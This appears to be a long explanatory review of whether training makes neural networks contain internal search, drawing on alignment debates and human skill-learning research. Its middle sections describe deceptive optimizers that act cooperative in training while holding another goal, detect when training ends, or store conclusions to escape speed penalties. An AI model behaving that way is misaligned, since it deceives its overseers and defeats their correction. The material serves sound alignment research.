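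The 2019 formula doesn't support the prediction as it stands, because it treats every extra bit as equally useful. It can support the prediction if performance has a maximum. Suppose that 12 bits are enough for perfect play in each of 200 kinds of situation, and that f(x) is again 10x². With 1,400 training bits, tuning alone provides seven bits per situation, and the network can reach 12 only by building the ten-bit search. With 2,400 training bits, tuning provides all 12, and even a tiny time penalty then favors the network without search. This example varies the amount of training, but more room to store heuristics could have a similar effect if training was long enough to learn them.

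The paper gives reasons why either a larger or a smaller network might be more likely to search. A larger network can run a wider range of algorithms, which may include search, while a smaller one is under more pressure to compress what it has learned, which may also favour search. How developers enlarge the network also matters. As one commenter pointed out, a learner that stores its answers in a table may have a very high capacity but a narrow range of algorithms, and enlarging the table will never make it search. Adding layers, however, gives a network more sequential steps in which it could search.

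### A game with no patterns to learn

Another commenter offered a game as a counterexample to the claim about heuristics. The game uses SHA-256, a function that turns any string into 256 bits that look random. On each turn, a player adds "A" or "B" to the end of a string, then replaces the string with the function's output. The first player wins if the string begins with a 1 after ten turns. The commenter suggested starting with an empty string for two players or a random string for one.

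The version with an empty string doesn't need search at run time. The players can make only 1,024 sequences of choices, and they face at most 1,023 positions along the way. Training could therefore store the best choice for every position in 128 bytes.

Random starting strings make this impossible if there are too many to store. SHA-256 is designed so that its output has no usable relation to its input, so a rule that looks at the string and picks a letter should win only half the time. But a single player who knows the function can calculate where different sequences of choices lead. Each sequence has about an even chance of winning, so the probability of finding a win by checking k of them is about 1 − 2^(−k), or 75 percent for two and 99.9 percent for ten. Searching the last four turns covers 16 endings, takes 30 calculations of the function, and would fail to find a win only about once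 in 65,000 games.

A time penalty wouldn't remove this search unless it was severe. A player who stops at the first winning sequence checks only about two on average. Suppose a win is worth one point and the player loses c points for each check. Guessing scores about 0.5 and searching scores about 1 − 2c, so searching is better whenever c is below a quarter.

An incentive to search doesn't guarantee that training will produce a network that can search. Calculating SHA-256 once takes 64 rounds of operations, each using the result of the last. A network with too few sequential steps for this could do no better than guess. Even in a deep enough network, gradient descent might never build the calculation, because getting half of the rounds right gives no better idea of the answer than getting none right.

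The sceptic agreed that heuristics were not enough for this game and restricted the claim to "realistic" tasks, which the sceptic couldn't yet define. Later, the sceptic became less sure that a network couldn't learn the one-player version with random starts, since a large enough network could memorise all the answers, and a network might achieve some accuracy without memorising them. Memorisation fails for random 256-bit strings because there are about 10^77 of them. Partial accuracy without memorisation would require a pattern that SHA-256 was designed not to have.

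Realistic tasks usually have more structure than the SHA-256 game. A chess position with an extra queen is normally better than the same position without it, and nearby roads tend to lead to nearby places, so a system can learn useful heuristics. The SHA-256 game therefore disproves the general claim but gives little evidence of how often search is necessary in practice.

One participant suggested machine learning as a realistic task that seems hard to do without search. The sceptic answered that humans, and networks trained to learn new tasks, learn reasonably well without doing what the sceptic would call search. Both participants agreed that simulating actions in a game with known rules was search, as was learning by trial and error when rewards are rare. The sceptic said that learning from frequent, detailed feedback seemed more like following instructions.

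The sceptic was also concerned more broadly that real systems might have wide-ranging abilities without dividing neatly into an objective and a search procedure that serves it. Humans, for instance, don't seem to have one fixed objective. Someone may want to start a family and later decide that public service would be more fulfilling. The sceptic thought a system like this might be either more or less dangerous than a neatly divided one.

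*Clarifying mesa-optimization* takes a similar view of current networks, predicting "a messy stack of heuristics combined with search-like abilities" rather than a clean tree search. It compares them to a chess grandmaster with one second to choose a move, who has no time for an elaborate search and relies on heuristics formed partly by longer searches in the past. If this is right, the larger-model prediction may be hard to test, because a network could gradually rely less on search without ever clearly stopping.

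### Novel cases that are rare

Thane Ruthenis, commenting on johnswentworth's essay, gave another reason to expect general problem solving. Agents in the real world often face problems so new that they can't have memorised even a roughly correct response. If failure is fatal, selection favours generality directly. Ruthenis suspected that human intelligence arose from a stronger form of this pressure, in which agents had to thrive in entirely new environments. johnswentworth agreed that his essay had missed an important point.

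Ruthenis thought that machine learning does something similar, because developers try not to repeat training examples. But the success of Ruoss and colleagues' chess network on unfamiliar puzzles suggests that a new example doesn't always need a new method.

Fatal failures are different because their effects compound. If an animal's habits fail in one situation out of every thousand and each failure kills it, the animal has only about a 37 percent chance of surviving a thousand situations, so an ability to handle the rare case would be extremely valuable. The same weakness barely hurts a network trained to classify images, because it raises the error rate by only 0.1 percentage points and training continues after each error.

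The 2019 formula assumes that training maximises performance in the worst situation, which gives rare cases as much weight as common ones. Ordinary training instead minimises average loss. If one of the 200 kinds of situation in the example made up half of the training data, each bit of tuning for that kind would raise average performance by half a bit, and the best amount of search would fall from ten bits to 0.1. But once performance on that kind could not improve further, extra tuning would have to go to the other 199, and about ten bits of search would be worthwhile again. Rare cases may therefore have little influence early in training and much more later.

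If the network searches on every input, a time penalty makes it more important how often search helps. In the example with a penalty of 0.01 bits per trial, blind search could gain at most 7.2 bits when it helped on every input. That maximum drops by one bit each time the share of inputs on which search helps is halved. If search helps on fewer than about one input in 144, the network does better not to search.

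The result changes if the network can detect when it needs to search. The penalty then applies only to inputs where search helps, and the ceiling stays at 7.2 bits however rare those inputs are. Such a network must distinguish unfamiliar cases from familiar ones and vary how much computation it uses. A standard transformer can't vary the amount within a single forward pass, but a model that writes out its reasoning can write more for harder problems.

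Weight decay penalises the weights that a search procedure uses, even if the network seldom runs it. Suppose this penalty adds 0.001 to the training loss, and searching lowers the loss by 2 on each input that needs it. Then at least one input in 2,000 has to need search for training to favour keeping the procedure. Below that rate, weight decay could gradually erode the procedure, even though it would still be very useful on the few inputs that need it.

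Failures can also compound in training when a system learns from long tasks and earns a reward only if it finishes. If each step has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being novel and a mistake there ruins the task, an agent that can't handle novel steps will complete only about 37 percent of thousand-step tasks, the same as the animal's chance of survival. Training on long tasks may therefore preserve search even when the novel steps that need it would barely affect the average loss if each step counted separately.

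But search doesn't always help in a new situation. The sceptic in the 2019 thread pointed out that it generalises well only if the system knows what actions are available, what they will lead to and how good those results would be. AlphaZero's tree search has the exact rules of the game. Developers didn't use that approach for Dota 2 or StarCraft II, and the sceptic thought it unclear how well it would work there if the system had to learn the rules too. A system's predictions are most likely to be wrong in unfamiliar situations, and a search based on bad predictions can choose a worse action than a cautious rule of thumb would.

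Nathan Helm-Burger, another commenter on johnswentworth's essay, proposed designing a set of problems to test whether a system can produce new heuristics for a particular problem or only reuses a few it has already found. He expected the first kind of system to cope far better with new tasks.

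## Whether the fastest program for a task can contain search

A moderate penalty on computation may shorten a network's search without removing it. To find out whether a stronger penalty would remove it, theorists consider the extreme case, in which training keeps only the program that performs well enough with the least computation. They often represent the program as a *Boolean circuit*, in which wires connect simple gates, and measure its computation by counting the gates. Each gate takes one or two bits and outputs one bit. An AND gate, for example, outputs 1 only if both its inputs are 1. The wires never form a loop, so each gate works once per input, and a longer computation needs more gates.

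A *minimal circuit* for a task has the fewest gates of any circuit that does the task to a required standard. Ordinary training puts much less pressure on size than this. But if even a minimal circuit can contain search, no penalty on circuit size, however strong, can guarantee a network without search. Hubinger and colleagues speculated in a 2019 paper that no minimal circuit is an internal optimizer.

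In *Open question* (2018), the alignment researcher Paul Christiano had asked a related question, whether the smallest circuit that solves a problem could be a "daemon". A daemon is a system with goals of its own that predicts well only because that helps it survive selection, and that may predict badly once conditions change. Christiano suspected that the smallest circuit couldn't be one, because a daemon has to work out whether it should predict well, while a circuit with the answer "yes" built in can skip that reasoning. The second circuit would be smaller, and it could never decide to stop predicting well.

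The obvious way to prove this is to show how to turn any daemon into a smaller circuit. Christiano saw that the conversion might be impossible in practice, because the daemon's parts could be so scrambled, as in cryptography, that no efficient procedure could separate them. A commenter replied that the proof only needs a smaller circuit to exist, whether or not anyone can find it quickly. Christiano also had no precise definition of a daemon. He thought the question mattered little in itself, because almost all realistic training also has a strong bias towards simplicity, but he hoped that answering it would produce useful concepts.

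Another commenter, Wei Dai, found a case the intuition doesn't cover. Suppose the task is to reproduce as successfully as humans did in their ancestral environment. A minimal circuit might save computation by pursuing tasty food and friends directly, instead of working out each time what would help it reproduce. It would then keep pursuing them in environments where they no longer helped. Christiano agreed, and said his argument plausibly applied only to systems that perform well as a means to some other end.

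### A minimal circuit that learns

In *Are minimal circuits deceptive?* (2019), Hubinger gave a conditional answer to Christiano's question. He used "deceptive" broadly to describe a policy (a rule for choosing actions) that fails harmfully on some input.

His argument starts with a large family of tasks. Each might be to label a new image, given some labelled ones. Suppose the smallest circuit with a good enough average score across the family works by learning, meaning that it searches for a good policy for each task and then runs it. Suppose also that the policy it finds for one of the tasks is deceptive.

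Hubinger then combines the whole family into a single task. This task begins by picking one of the N original tasks at random, with equal probability, and from then on everything happens exactly as it would in that task. If V₁(π) is the expected score of policy π on the first original task, V₂(π) its score on the second, and so on, its expected score on the combined task is

V(π) = (V₁(π) + V₂(π) + … + V_N(π)) / N

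which is just its average across the family. If the required score also stays the same, exactly the same circuits reach it, and the smallest of them is still the one that learns. Sometimes the combined task will present it with the images that lead it to find and run the deceptive policy. There is therefore a single task whose minimal circuit is deceptive.

The proof doesn't show that any such family exists. Hubinger thought one was plausible because people already use machine learning to solve problems like image classification. He concluded that a penalty on computation couldn't be a complete solution, though it might be part of one.

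A circuit with no gates to spare can still run a wasteful or harmful policy, because searching for the fastest policy usually takes longer than searching for one that works. Suppose a procedure tests programs in order of length. There are about two million programs of up to 20 bits and two trillion of up to 40 bits. If a 20-bit program solves the task in 1,000 steps and a 40-bit program solves it in one, finding the short program takes up to about two billion steps. Finding the long one takes up to about two trillion, even if the procedure runs each candidate for only one step. Unless the circuit will use the policy billions of times, finding and running the short, slow program takes fewer steps in total. Christiano had already argued that a strong enough preference for short programs could select deceptive ones.

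Penalizing the outer circuit therefore doesn't automatically penalize what its internal search finds. Hubinger left open whether some training objective could make the inner search look for minimal circuits too. Christiano later called the argument "a reasonably convincing negative answer" to his question. But he asked whether the search for minimal circuits can itself produce deception, or whether something else is always responsible. If the search doesn't produce deception, developers might be able to apply the same penalty to any learning inside the network.

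### Storing the policies

A commenter on *Are minimal circuits deceptive?* asked why a minimal circuit would learn policies at all. People use machine learning to recognise images because they can't write a program that does it directly, but such a program would be faster. A minimal circuit is the smallest of all possible circuits, including those nobody knows how to write. It could contain finished policies for every task and a few conditions for choosing between them.

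Hubinger answered that stored policies take up more room as the number of tasks grows, while a learning algorithm stays the same size. Suppose each finished policy takes 10,000 gates and a circuit that can learn any of them takes ten million. Storing the policies takes fewer gates if there are fewer than 1,000 tasks, but for 100,000 tasks it takes a billion, a hundred times as many as the learning circuit.

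This answer depends on counting gates. An ordinary computer can choose one of 100,000 stored policies with about 17 yes-or-no tests and then run only that one, so run time barely increases with the number of tasks. A circuit needs gates for every policy it contains. Hubinger accepted that a minimal circuit and a fastest program are different. Standard neural networks are more like circuits in this respect, since they use almost all their weights on every input.

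He also gave an example in which storing answers in a table fails even if only speed counts. The task is to find the lowest point of any convex function, which is shaped like a bowl, so going downhill leads to the bottom. There are infinitely many such functions, and Hubinger would have been surprised if anything were faster than a method like gradient descent. The commenter agreed that a table couldn't handle infinitely many inputs, but still expected the fastest program to combine very good heuristics that solve problems directly. Some convex functions do have a direct solution. The lowest point of ax² + bx + c, when a is positive, is at x = −b/(2a), and a program that uses this formula needs neither a table nor a search.

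Another commenter noticed that the proof doesn't use the assumption that the circuit searches, or anything specific to deception. It works for any property that a circuit can show on some input. If the minimal circuit for a family of tasks has the property on one of them, the minimal circuit for the combined task has it too. Hubinger agreed, and said he had described the circuit as learning in order to give a plausible reason for the assumptions to hold. The proof can therefore be adapted to the 2019 conjecture about internal optimizers, but it would only show that if the minimal circuit for a family searches, so does the minimal circuit for a single task. Someone would still have to find a family whose minimal circuit searches.

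Vendrov doubts that premise for current networks. When a reader of *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search* asked how his view fitted with Hubinger's, he called the two "mostly orthogonal". Hubinger had considered what would follow if search were the most efficient method, and whether a penalty could completely rule out deception. Vendrov argued that it usually isn't the most efficient method, and was interested in what training produces by default. He thought a similar reduction could probably work for small weights, which he said gradient descent favours instead of minimal circuits.

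### Predicting an opponent that plans

Vanessa Kosoy offered another counterexample in reply to Christiano. A developer playing a series of games trains a circuit to predict the opponent's moves. If the opponent plans, an accurate circuit may have to reproduce the planning, and so contain an adversary. This might seem unfair, because the task was to predict an adversary, so Kosoy supposed that later games differ from the training games and that the opponent knows this. During training, the opponent plays the part of a different agent, one that looks for strategies whose best response is most vulnerable to counterattack. The minimal circuit contains that agent as well. The developer wins the training games but loses the later ones, because the agent inside the circuit gives misleading predictions.

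Demski described this as an example of control without internal search. He expected a minimal circuit to store something like a compressed record of a search's results, which could be just as dangerous as searching. Kosoy disagreed with the description, arguing that the opponent presumably searches, so a circuit that simulates it also searches. She pointed out that a circuit can simulate a program without being vastly larger than the program's run time. In standard constructions, simulating T steps of computation takes roughly T log T gates.

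Demski accepted this and suggested a rough threshold for when the minimal circuit would search rather than store a table of answers. An input of n bits can take 2ⁿ values, so a full table needs about 2ⁿ entries, or about a trillion for 40 bits. A search that takes a million steps would need something like 20 million gates, so the minimal circuit would run the search. The table would be smaller only if the search took around a trillion steps or more. But Demski compared only these two options, and a good rule could be smaller than both. Kosoy's circuit therefore has to search only if nothing simpler than the opponent's planning predicts the opponent's moves equally well.

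Another commenter suggested that a minimal circuit might pursue a goal more effectively than its task requires. Suppose the task is to predict, with reasonable accuracy, an agent that pursues a goal but makes random mistakes. Storing the mistakes takes extra gates, so the smallest circuit may leave them out and act like a more competent version of the agent.

### Counting time and length together

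The *speed prior* is a less extreme way to favour fast programs. A prior gives each possible explanation a weight before any data arrive. The Solomonoff prior, a standard idealisation of preferring simple explanations, gives a program of ℓ bits the weight 2^(−ℓ), however long the program runs. Schmidhuber (2002), in *The Speed Prior*, proposed an alternative that also takes account of run time. Filan, Hutter and Leike (2016), in *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors*, studied a variant in which a program that takes t steps has the weight

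2^(−ℓ) / t

so that doubling the run time reduces the weight as much as adding one bit to the program. In Schmidhuber's version, up to a constant factor, 2^(−2ℓ) replaces 2^(−ℓ), and one extra bit matters as much as a fourfold increase in run time.

Neither version penalizes running time heavily. In the maze with 10,000 junctions, the list of turns is 10,000 bits long and the general solver is 4,000. Suppose the list takes 10,000 steps to follow and the solver takes a billion. In the variant that Filan and colleagues studied, the solver's penalty for being 100,000 times slower is about 17 bits, far less than the 6,000 bits it saves by being shorter. A training penalty that grows in proportion to the number of steps could easily reverse this result.

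Because these priors still take program length into account, predictors that use them can learn general rules. Filan and colleagues proved that a predictor using their prior makes only a logarithmic number of errors on any sequence that a program can generate in polynomial time, meaning that the program's run time grows no faster than some fixed power of the sequence's length. But computing either prior exactly takes more than polynomial time, so developers can't train with one directly.

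AI safety researchers use "speed prior" more loosely, to cover many kinds of preference for less computation. In *Musings on the Speed Prior* (2022), Hubinger included preferences for small circuits, for shallow ones, and for programs with a low average or maximum run time. He noted that run time alone can't define a proper prior over programs, because weights based only on run time don't add up to a finite total. Circuit size can define one, because the number of gates is also a kind of description length.

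Training that rewarded only speed would produce a table of the training answers. A program can find any of a million sorted entries in about 20 comparisons, however complicated the rule that produced them, but the table would be useless for any other input. *Musings on the Speed Prior* describes a milder version of the problem, in which a program has to model spheres bouncing in a box. With 100 spheres, there are 4,950 pairs that might collide. If each sphere only meets six neighbours during training, the program can check 300 pairs and ignore the rest, which is much faster but fails once the spheres mix. Hubinger thought that more varied training data could correct this, and was unsure how serious the problem would be in practice.

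### Removing deception without removing search

Yonadav Shavit argued in *The Speed + Simplicity Prior is probably anti-deceptive* (2022) that a suitable balance of preferences for speed and simplicity would disfavor deceptive optimizers. He considered the two together because neural network training already favors simplicity, so any preference for speed would be combined with that bias.

Shavit compared three programs, all of which search. An honest optimizer stores a goal that matches what training rewards and pursues it directly. A simple deceptive optimizer stores a different, simpler goal. In every training episode, it has to work out again that it should appear cooperative and what training rewards. A fast deceptive optimizer stores both goals and a test for whether training is over, so it is longer than the honest optimizer and, because it has to run the test, slightly slower. The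 simple deceptive optimizer is shorter than the honest one but slower, so which of those two training favors depends on how it weighs length against speed.

For example, suppose the honest program needs 200 extra bits to store its goal and runs for 10,000 steps, while the simpler deceptive program runs for 11,000. Training favors the honest program if the penalty for each step is more than 0.2 bits. Under the prior that Filan and colleagues studied, the penalty for the extra 1,000 steps is only about 0.14 bits in total, so the deceptive program is strongly favored. Shavit's argument requires a much stronger penalty on time.

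Shavit's intuition was that storing a useful fact usually takes less computation than rediscovering it by search, since a search has to consider several wrong answers along the way. He cited the steady improvement of chess programs on a fixed amount of computation, where a few years of human work on heuristics saved as much computation as a large increase in hardware would have added. The chess example is suggestive, but chess heuristics are very different from knowledge of what training rewards. Shavit asked others to estimate the exchange rate between stored knowledge and search.

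He proposed starting a network with only a few rounds of computation per action and adding more only if it couldn't perform well. The honest program should fit within the limit before the simple deceptive one does. *Deception?! I ain't got time for that!* (2022), by Paul Colognese, also argues that penalizing computation disfavours deception. Colognese preferred penalizing average run time to penalizing the maximum. If the hardest input needs 1,000 steps and an easy one needs 100, a limit of 1,000 leaves 900 steps for deceptive reasoning on the easy input.

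Either approach could fail if the network has memory. Hubinger pointed out that a deceptive network able to save its conclusions about training would only have to look them up, which takes little time. Shavit agreed that a speed penalty might have no effect on a network that keeps memories between episodes. Hubinger's 2019 argument raises another problem, because a network that learns policies internally may choose them for simplicity even if training selected the network for speed. Shavit's argument also doesn't cover a network that acquires a bad goal early in training and later protects it.

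Shavit's honest program is still an internal optimizer and may pursue the wrong goal outside training. He said in the comments that his argument addressed only deceptive optimizers. To remove the honest one as well, a time penalty would have to be large enough to favour programs that don't search. Suppose that replacing the honest program's search with a table would add a million bits to its length and save nearly all of its 10,000 steps. Training would favour the table only if the penalty exceeded about 100 bits per step, which is 500 times the penalty needed to rule out the simple deceptive program. Between those two values, training would favour an honest optimizer that still searches.

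## What human skill learning shows

A beginner works out each step of a task, and after enough practice the right response comes to mind. Psychologists and AI researchers have modelled this change in detail since the 1980s. In their models, practice supplies fast responses to familiar problems but leaves the slower method in place, even though everyday experience makes it seem natural that search would be compiled away.

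### From facts to rules

In *Skill Acquisition* (1985), the psychologist John Anderson described his 1982 theory that skills form through *knowledge compilation*. A beginner has some facts about the task and a few *weak methods*, which are general procedures such as trial and error or copying a worked example. These methods work on almost any task because they use nothing specific to it, which is also what makes them weak. Compilation turns them into specific IF-THEN rules in two steps.

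Anderson's examples come from the programming language LISP, in which the function CONS puts an item at the front of a list and the function CAR returns a list's first item. Suppose a student has to put the first item of list A at the front of list B. The student starts with a general rule:

IF the goal is to get some result, and a known operation gets it, THEN carry out the steps of that operation.

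To use this rule, the student has to remember what CONS does and keep it in mind while working. The first step of compilation, *proceduralization*, builds the fact into the rule:

IF the goal is to insert an item into a list, THEN write CONS, then write code for the item and the list.

The same thing happens with CAR, giving a second specific rule. The other step, *composition*, merges rules that the student used one after the other to reach a goal:

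IF the goal is to insert the first item of A into B, THEN write CONS and CAR, then write code for A and B.

If A is (p q) and B is (r s), the program returns (p r s). One rule now replaces two uses of the general rule and two remembered facts.

The first effects can appear after a single problem. Students using a computer tutor wrote a simple LISP function and then a slightly harder one. The median number of errors in the standard opening of the definition fell from two to zero, and the median time to type it fell from 237 seconds to 96. Another experiment tested composition more directly by having students work out the results of pairs of functions over four days. Some pairs appeared three times as often as others, but each individual function appeared equally often. Students took an average of 6.55 seconds on the frequent pairs and 8.61 on the rare ones, so they had learned something about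 the pairs themselves. Anderson attributed the difference partly to composition and partly to the merged rules growing stronger with use.

The new rules are much less flexible than the facts behind them. Over the same four days, the students' average time to work out what a piece of code would return fell from 18.2 seconds to 10.0, and their accuracy rose from 58 to 85 percent. They also did a few reverse problems, writing code that would return a given result. These drew on the same facts about LISP, but accuracy rose only from 71 to 74 percent. General-purpose search can be used for many goals, but the students' compiled skill helped only with the one they had practised.

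Compiled rules can also fire where they do harm. People who have learned one way to solve a series of problems often keep using it when an easier way becomes available. Anderson explained this as perfect transfer, in which the old rules carry over intact but no longer suit the problem. A network full of heuristics could fail the same way in an unfamiliar situation.

### What happens to the search afterwards

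Anderson's theory describes people, but a similar mechanism runs in Soar, a computer system intended as a general problem solver. *Chunking in Soar* (Laird, Rosenbloom and Newell, 1985) explains how it learns. Soar chooses what to do with rules that express preferences among the options. If the rules don't settle the choice, Soar has reached an *impasse*. It then sets a subgoal of resolving the impasse and searches for an answer. When it finds one, it stores the result as a new rule, called a *chunk*. The rule's IF part lists the features of the original situation that the search used, and its THEN part gives the result.

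One of their examples is the Eight Puzzle, in which eight numbered tiles slide within a three-by-three frame that has one gap. The gap starts at the middle of the left edge, and Soar's first goal is to move it to the centre. Three tiles could slide into the gap and no rule favours any of them, so Soar tries one. Sliding the centre tile left achieves the goal, so Soar prefers that move and stores a chunk. When a similar choice comes up again, the chunk supplies the preference immediately and there is no impasse. The chunk omits anything the search didn't examine, so it can also apply to new arrangements of the tiles.

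Soar keeps its ability to search because chunking adds rules without deleting or changing existing ones. An unfamiliar choice therefore still produces an impasse and a new search. One version of the method stores chunks only for subgoals that needed no further subgoals. Once chunks can handle those, the subgoals above them can be chunked too, so search on a familiar task disappears from the lowest subgoals upward. An observer who watched Soar only on that task might conclude that it could no longer search.

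### When stored rules slow a system down

Replacing search with stored rules doesn't always save time. Tambe, Newell and Rosenbloom (1990), in *The Problem of Expensive Chunks and its Solution by Restricting Expressiveness*, measured how chunking affected Soar's speed on eight tasks. On a magic-square puzzle, five new chunks reduced the number of actions by a factor of 6.6, but each action took about 25 times as long, so Soar became four times slower. On a set of logical syllogisms, ten chunks reduced the number of actions by a factor of 11.6 and barely affected the time for each, so Soar became about ten times faster.

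The slowdown came from checking whether a chunk applied. A chunk removes a deliberate search, but recognising the situation it applies to can require another search. Suppose a rule's IF part requires a path of two links from the current position to some other point. Soar has to follow every link from the current position, and then every link from each point it reaches. If every point has five links and the rule requires a path of six links, Soar may have to check 5^6, or 15,625, combinations.

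Tambe and colleagues found expensive chunks in only four of the several dozen tasks that researchers had tried in Soar. To fix this, they restricted how rules could describe a situation, so that the work of matching a rule could grow only linearly. The restriction made the language less expressive, and programmers had to describe some tasks differently.

Expensive chunks are one case of what AI researchers call the *utility problem*. *Acquiring effective search control rules*, which describes a learning system called PRODIGY, says a rule is useful only if it saves more time in total than the system spends testing whether it applies. For example, a rule that saves two seconds but applies in one situation out of a hundred saves an average of 0.02 seconds per situation. If testing the rule takes longer than that, the system would be faster without it, searching in the few situations where it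 would have applied. Pressure to reduce run time would then favour search over precomputation.

A standard neural network avoids this problem, because a forward pass takes the same time however many heuristics the weights contain. But each heuristic still takes up limited capacity in the weights that could be used for something else, so rarely useful heuristics are the least worth storing in a network too.

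### A race between recall and calculation

Anderson and the developers of Soar described practice as building new rules. Logan (1988), in *Toward an Instance Theory of Automatization*, proposed instead that people remember more and more answers. Children first add small numbers by counting, which is slow but reliable. Each time they solve 7 + 8, they store a separate memory of it, which Logan called an instance. When they see 7 + 8 again, these memories race against one another and against counting, and the first to finish supplies the answer.

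Recall soon finishes first most of the time, even if no single memory is faster than counting. Suppose counting and each memory have the same spread of finishing times. A child who has solved a problem nine times has nine memories of it, so counting has only a one-in-ten chance of finishing first. After 99 times, the chance is one in a hundred.

The winning time also falls, because the fastest of many runners tends to be faster than the fastest of a few. Logan showed that response times should follow

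RT = a + bN^(−c)

where N is the number of times the person has met the problem, a is the shortest possible time, b is the amount that practice can save and c is the rate of learning. If a is 0.5 seconds, b is 2 and c is 0.5, the response takes 2.5 seconds the first time, 1.5 the fourth time and 0.7 the hundredth. The early gains are large and the later ones small, which is the usual pattern when people practice.

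Logan also simulated races between counting (or any other calculation) and recall, using different combinations of speeds. Averaged over all the combinations, calculation won 21 percent of races after 16 encounters with a problem and 16 percent after 32. Calculation was as fast as before and won less often only because it was racing against more memories.

In this theory, therefore, practice doesn't remove the slow method. A person may decide to stop using it, but adults who know their sums by heart can still count. They also need a way to calculate sums they haven't memorised. Someone adding 47 and 38 can recall that 7 + 8 is 15 and work out the rest, much as a maze solver might use stored solutions for familiar stretches of a new maze.

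Researchers dispute the details of the race. The psychologist Timothy Rickard had people practise invented arithmetic problems and found that they relied entirely on memory by about the 60th exposure to each problem. Response times followed Logan's curve while people were calculating and while they were recalling, but not across the switch between the two. Rickard concluded that the results did not support the instance theory. But he agreed that learning was highly specific to the practised problems, so on his account, too, people go back to calculating when they get a new problem.

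### How the brain chooses between planning and habit

In Logan's race, the faster route determines the response. In 2005, Daw, Niv and Dayan proposed in *Uncertainty-based competition between prefrontal and dorsolateral striatal systems for behavioral control* that the brain has two systems and uses whichever it expects to be more accurate. One plans by tree search, much as a chess program does. The other uses *caching*, which stores each action's expected long-run value as a single number, with no record of where that value comes from.

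Experiments on rats can distinguish tree search from cached values. A rat learns to press a lever for a food pellet, which it then eats. Experimenters later make the food unattractive, for instance by pairing it with illness, and see whether the rat still presses the lever. They deliver no food during this test, so the rat can't learn anything from pressing. If the food was worth 1 and is now worth 0, tree search follows the chain from lever to pellet to eating and gives pressing a value of 0. The cached value of pressing stays at 1, because the rat hasn't received the food from pressing since it became unattractive.

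Rats with moderate training press less after the change, as planners should, while rats with extensive training keep pressing. But extensive training did not have this effect when rats could perform two different actions for two different foods. Weaker evidence also suggests that planning continues to control entering the tray, the last action before the reward.

Daw and colleagues explained all of this with a single rule, that the brain uses whichever system has the less uncertain estimate. Early in training, tree search is less uncertain. Once a rat learns that there is food in the tray, tree search can immediately use this to value every action that leads there, whereas cached values pass back through the sequence one action at a time. Cached values become less uncertain with experience, but tree search never becomes exact, because the brain can't follow every branch and each further step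 adds some error. The cache therefore takes over for the lever, which is two steps from the food, but not for the tray, which is only one step away.

With two actions and two foods, the same amount of experience provides less evidence about each. In the model, the world can also change, so old experience gradually loses its value. As a result, the cache never gathers enough recent evidence to overtake planning. This agrees with Hubinger and colleagues' argument that varied tasks favour search, and the mechanism is similar, since a fixed amount of learning has to cover more cases. The model offers less support for the idea that pressure to save time creates habits, because limited computation matters in it only by making planning less accurate. Daw and colleagues noted, however, that the brain could also weigh the time and energy that further search would take.

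The best evidence that habits leave planning intact comes from rats with brain damage. After damage to one part of the striatum, a region deep in the brain, rats still learned to press the lever but never formed the habit, however long they trained. Damage to the infralimbic cortex made rats that already had the habit respond to the value of the food again. Their ability to plan must have survived the training, even though their behaviour no longer showed it. Researchers later adapted these tests for brain imaging in people, and the results supported and extended those from rodents.

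The two systems are less clearly divided than in the model. *Looking deeper into the algorithms underlying human planning*, a 2026 review by Kuperwajs, Russek and colleagues, notes that sophisticated habit learning can look like planning, and that planning from mistaken beliefs about a task can look like habit. People may also combine the two by planning a few steps ahead and using habitual values for later steps. With three options at each of ten steps, a complete search covers 59,049 sequences, while searching only the first three steps covers 27.

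The review also describes how the fast system may learn habits from the planner's calculations as well as from real experience. Some planning seems to take place during rest. Learning from the planner is probably the closest thing in the brain to compiling search, and the planner is still there afterwards.

### Practice can also deepen search

During the 2019 dispute over whether "just heuristics" could play chess at any level, one participant described watching their child play logic puzzles. With a new game, the child first tried moves more or less at random and backtracked when they failed. After some practice, the child could recognise a solution earlier and earlier in the search, and sometimes saw it immediately. When the puzzles became harder, or changed so that those intuitions were useless, the child went back to trial and error.

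This is one parent's impression, but it fits what the models predict. The child searched more briefly as stored knowledge improved, and went back to searching when that knowledge ran out. A test that stopped before the harder puzzles would have shown only the child's intuition.

In games that keep presenting new positions, practice can even make people search further. In *Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay*, van Opheusden, Kuperwajs and colleagues (2023) studied people playing a larger relative of tic-tac-toe, in which two players take turns placing tokens on a four-by-nine board and try to get four in a row. They chose a game complex enough to reward planning, unlike most laboratory tasks, but simple enough for them to measure that planning, unlike chess. An earlier version of the work, by van Opheusden, Galbiati and colleagues (2021), describes how they built a computer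 model of the players' thinking and checked it against their moves, response times and eye movements.

*Searching for answers* (2023), a commentary on whether expertise comes mainly from recognising patterns or from looking ahead, reports that players in the study searched more deeply as they became more skilled. Nobody can observe planning directly, so the search depths are estimates that depend on the study's model of planning being roughly right.

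*People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new games* reports that, in data from players with hours of experience, a model of their play examined an average of 636 positions before choosing a move, which corresponds to looking about five moves ahead. An exhaustive search to that depth from an empty board would examine about 46.7 million positions, counting each order of moves separately. The experienced players must therefore have had good heuristics for choosing which positions to examine. For people new to a game, the paper proposes a different model that judges positions more simply and searches less deeply.

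Better heuristics could explain the extra depth. Suppose a player has time to examine 400 positions. If ten moves look plausible in each position, the player can cover everything up to two moves ahead, which takes 111 positions, but not three, which takes 1,111. A player who has learned to consider only the best three moves can cover everything up to five moves ahead, which takes 364. Practice has replaced some of the search, and the player uses the time saved to look further ahead.

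People don't always plan as deeply as they can. *Adaptive planning depth in human problem-solving* compared people's first attempts at collecting gems in a puzzle with computer planners that looked between one and eight steps ahead. Some puzzles needed only one step of planning and others up to eight. At every level, the planner with the smallest sufficient depth best matched people's behaviour. This looks like a response to efficiency pressure. The participants saved effort by adjusting how far they searched, and still searched deeply when a puzzle required it.

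Expertise may work differently in language models. *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning* (2026) analysed the written reasoning of models playing four-in-a-row. The models searched less deeply than people, and their search depth did not help explain how well they played once the researchers accounted for how many alternatives they considered at each point. In people, expertise depended mainly on depth. Studies of human players may therefore not show how these models improve.

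### Where the analogy breaks down

When people face the same problems repeatedly, stored responses take over from search, which supports the first part of the compilation claim. There is much less evidence for the second part, that the search process then disappears. Networks also differ from people in ways that could make them either more or less likely to lose that process.

The first difference is how new learning affects old abilities. In one of Anderson's experiments, people used a text editor for two days, then a version with the keys rearranged for two days, then the original again. They were no slower on the original than when they had last used it. Soar protects old knowledge completely because it never changes a rule. Gradient descent has no such protection because it stores everything in the same weights. A network that trains on one task and then another can lose much of its ability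 at the first, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting.

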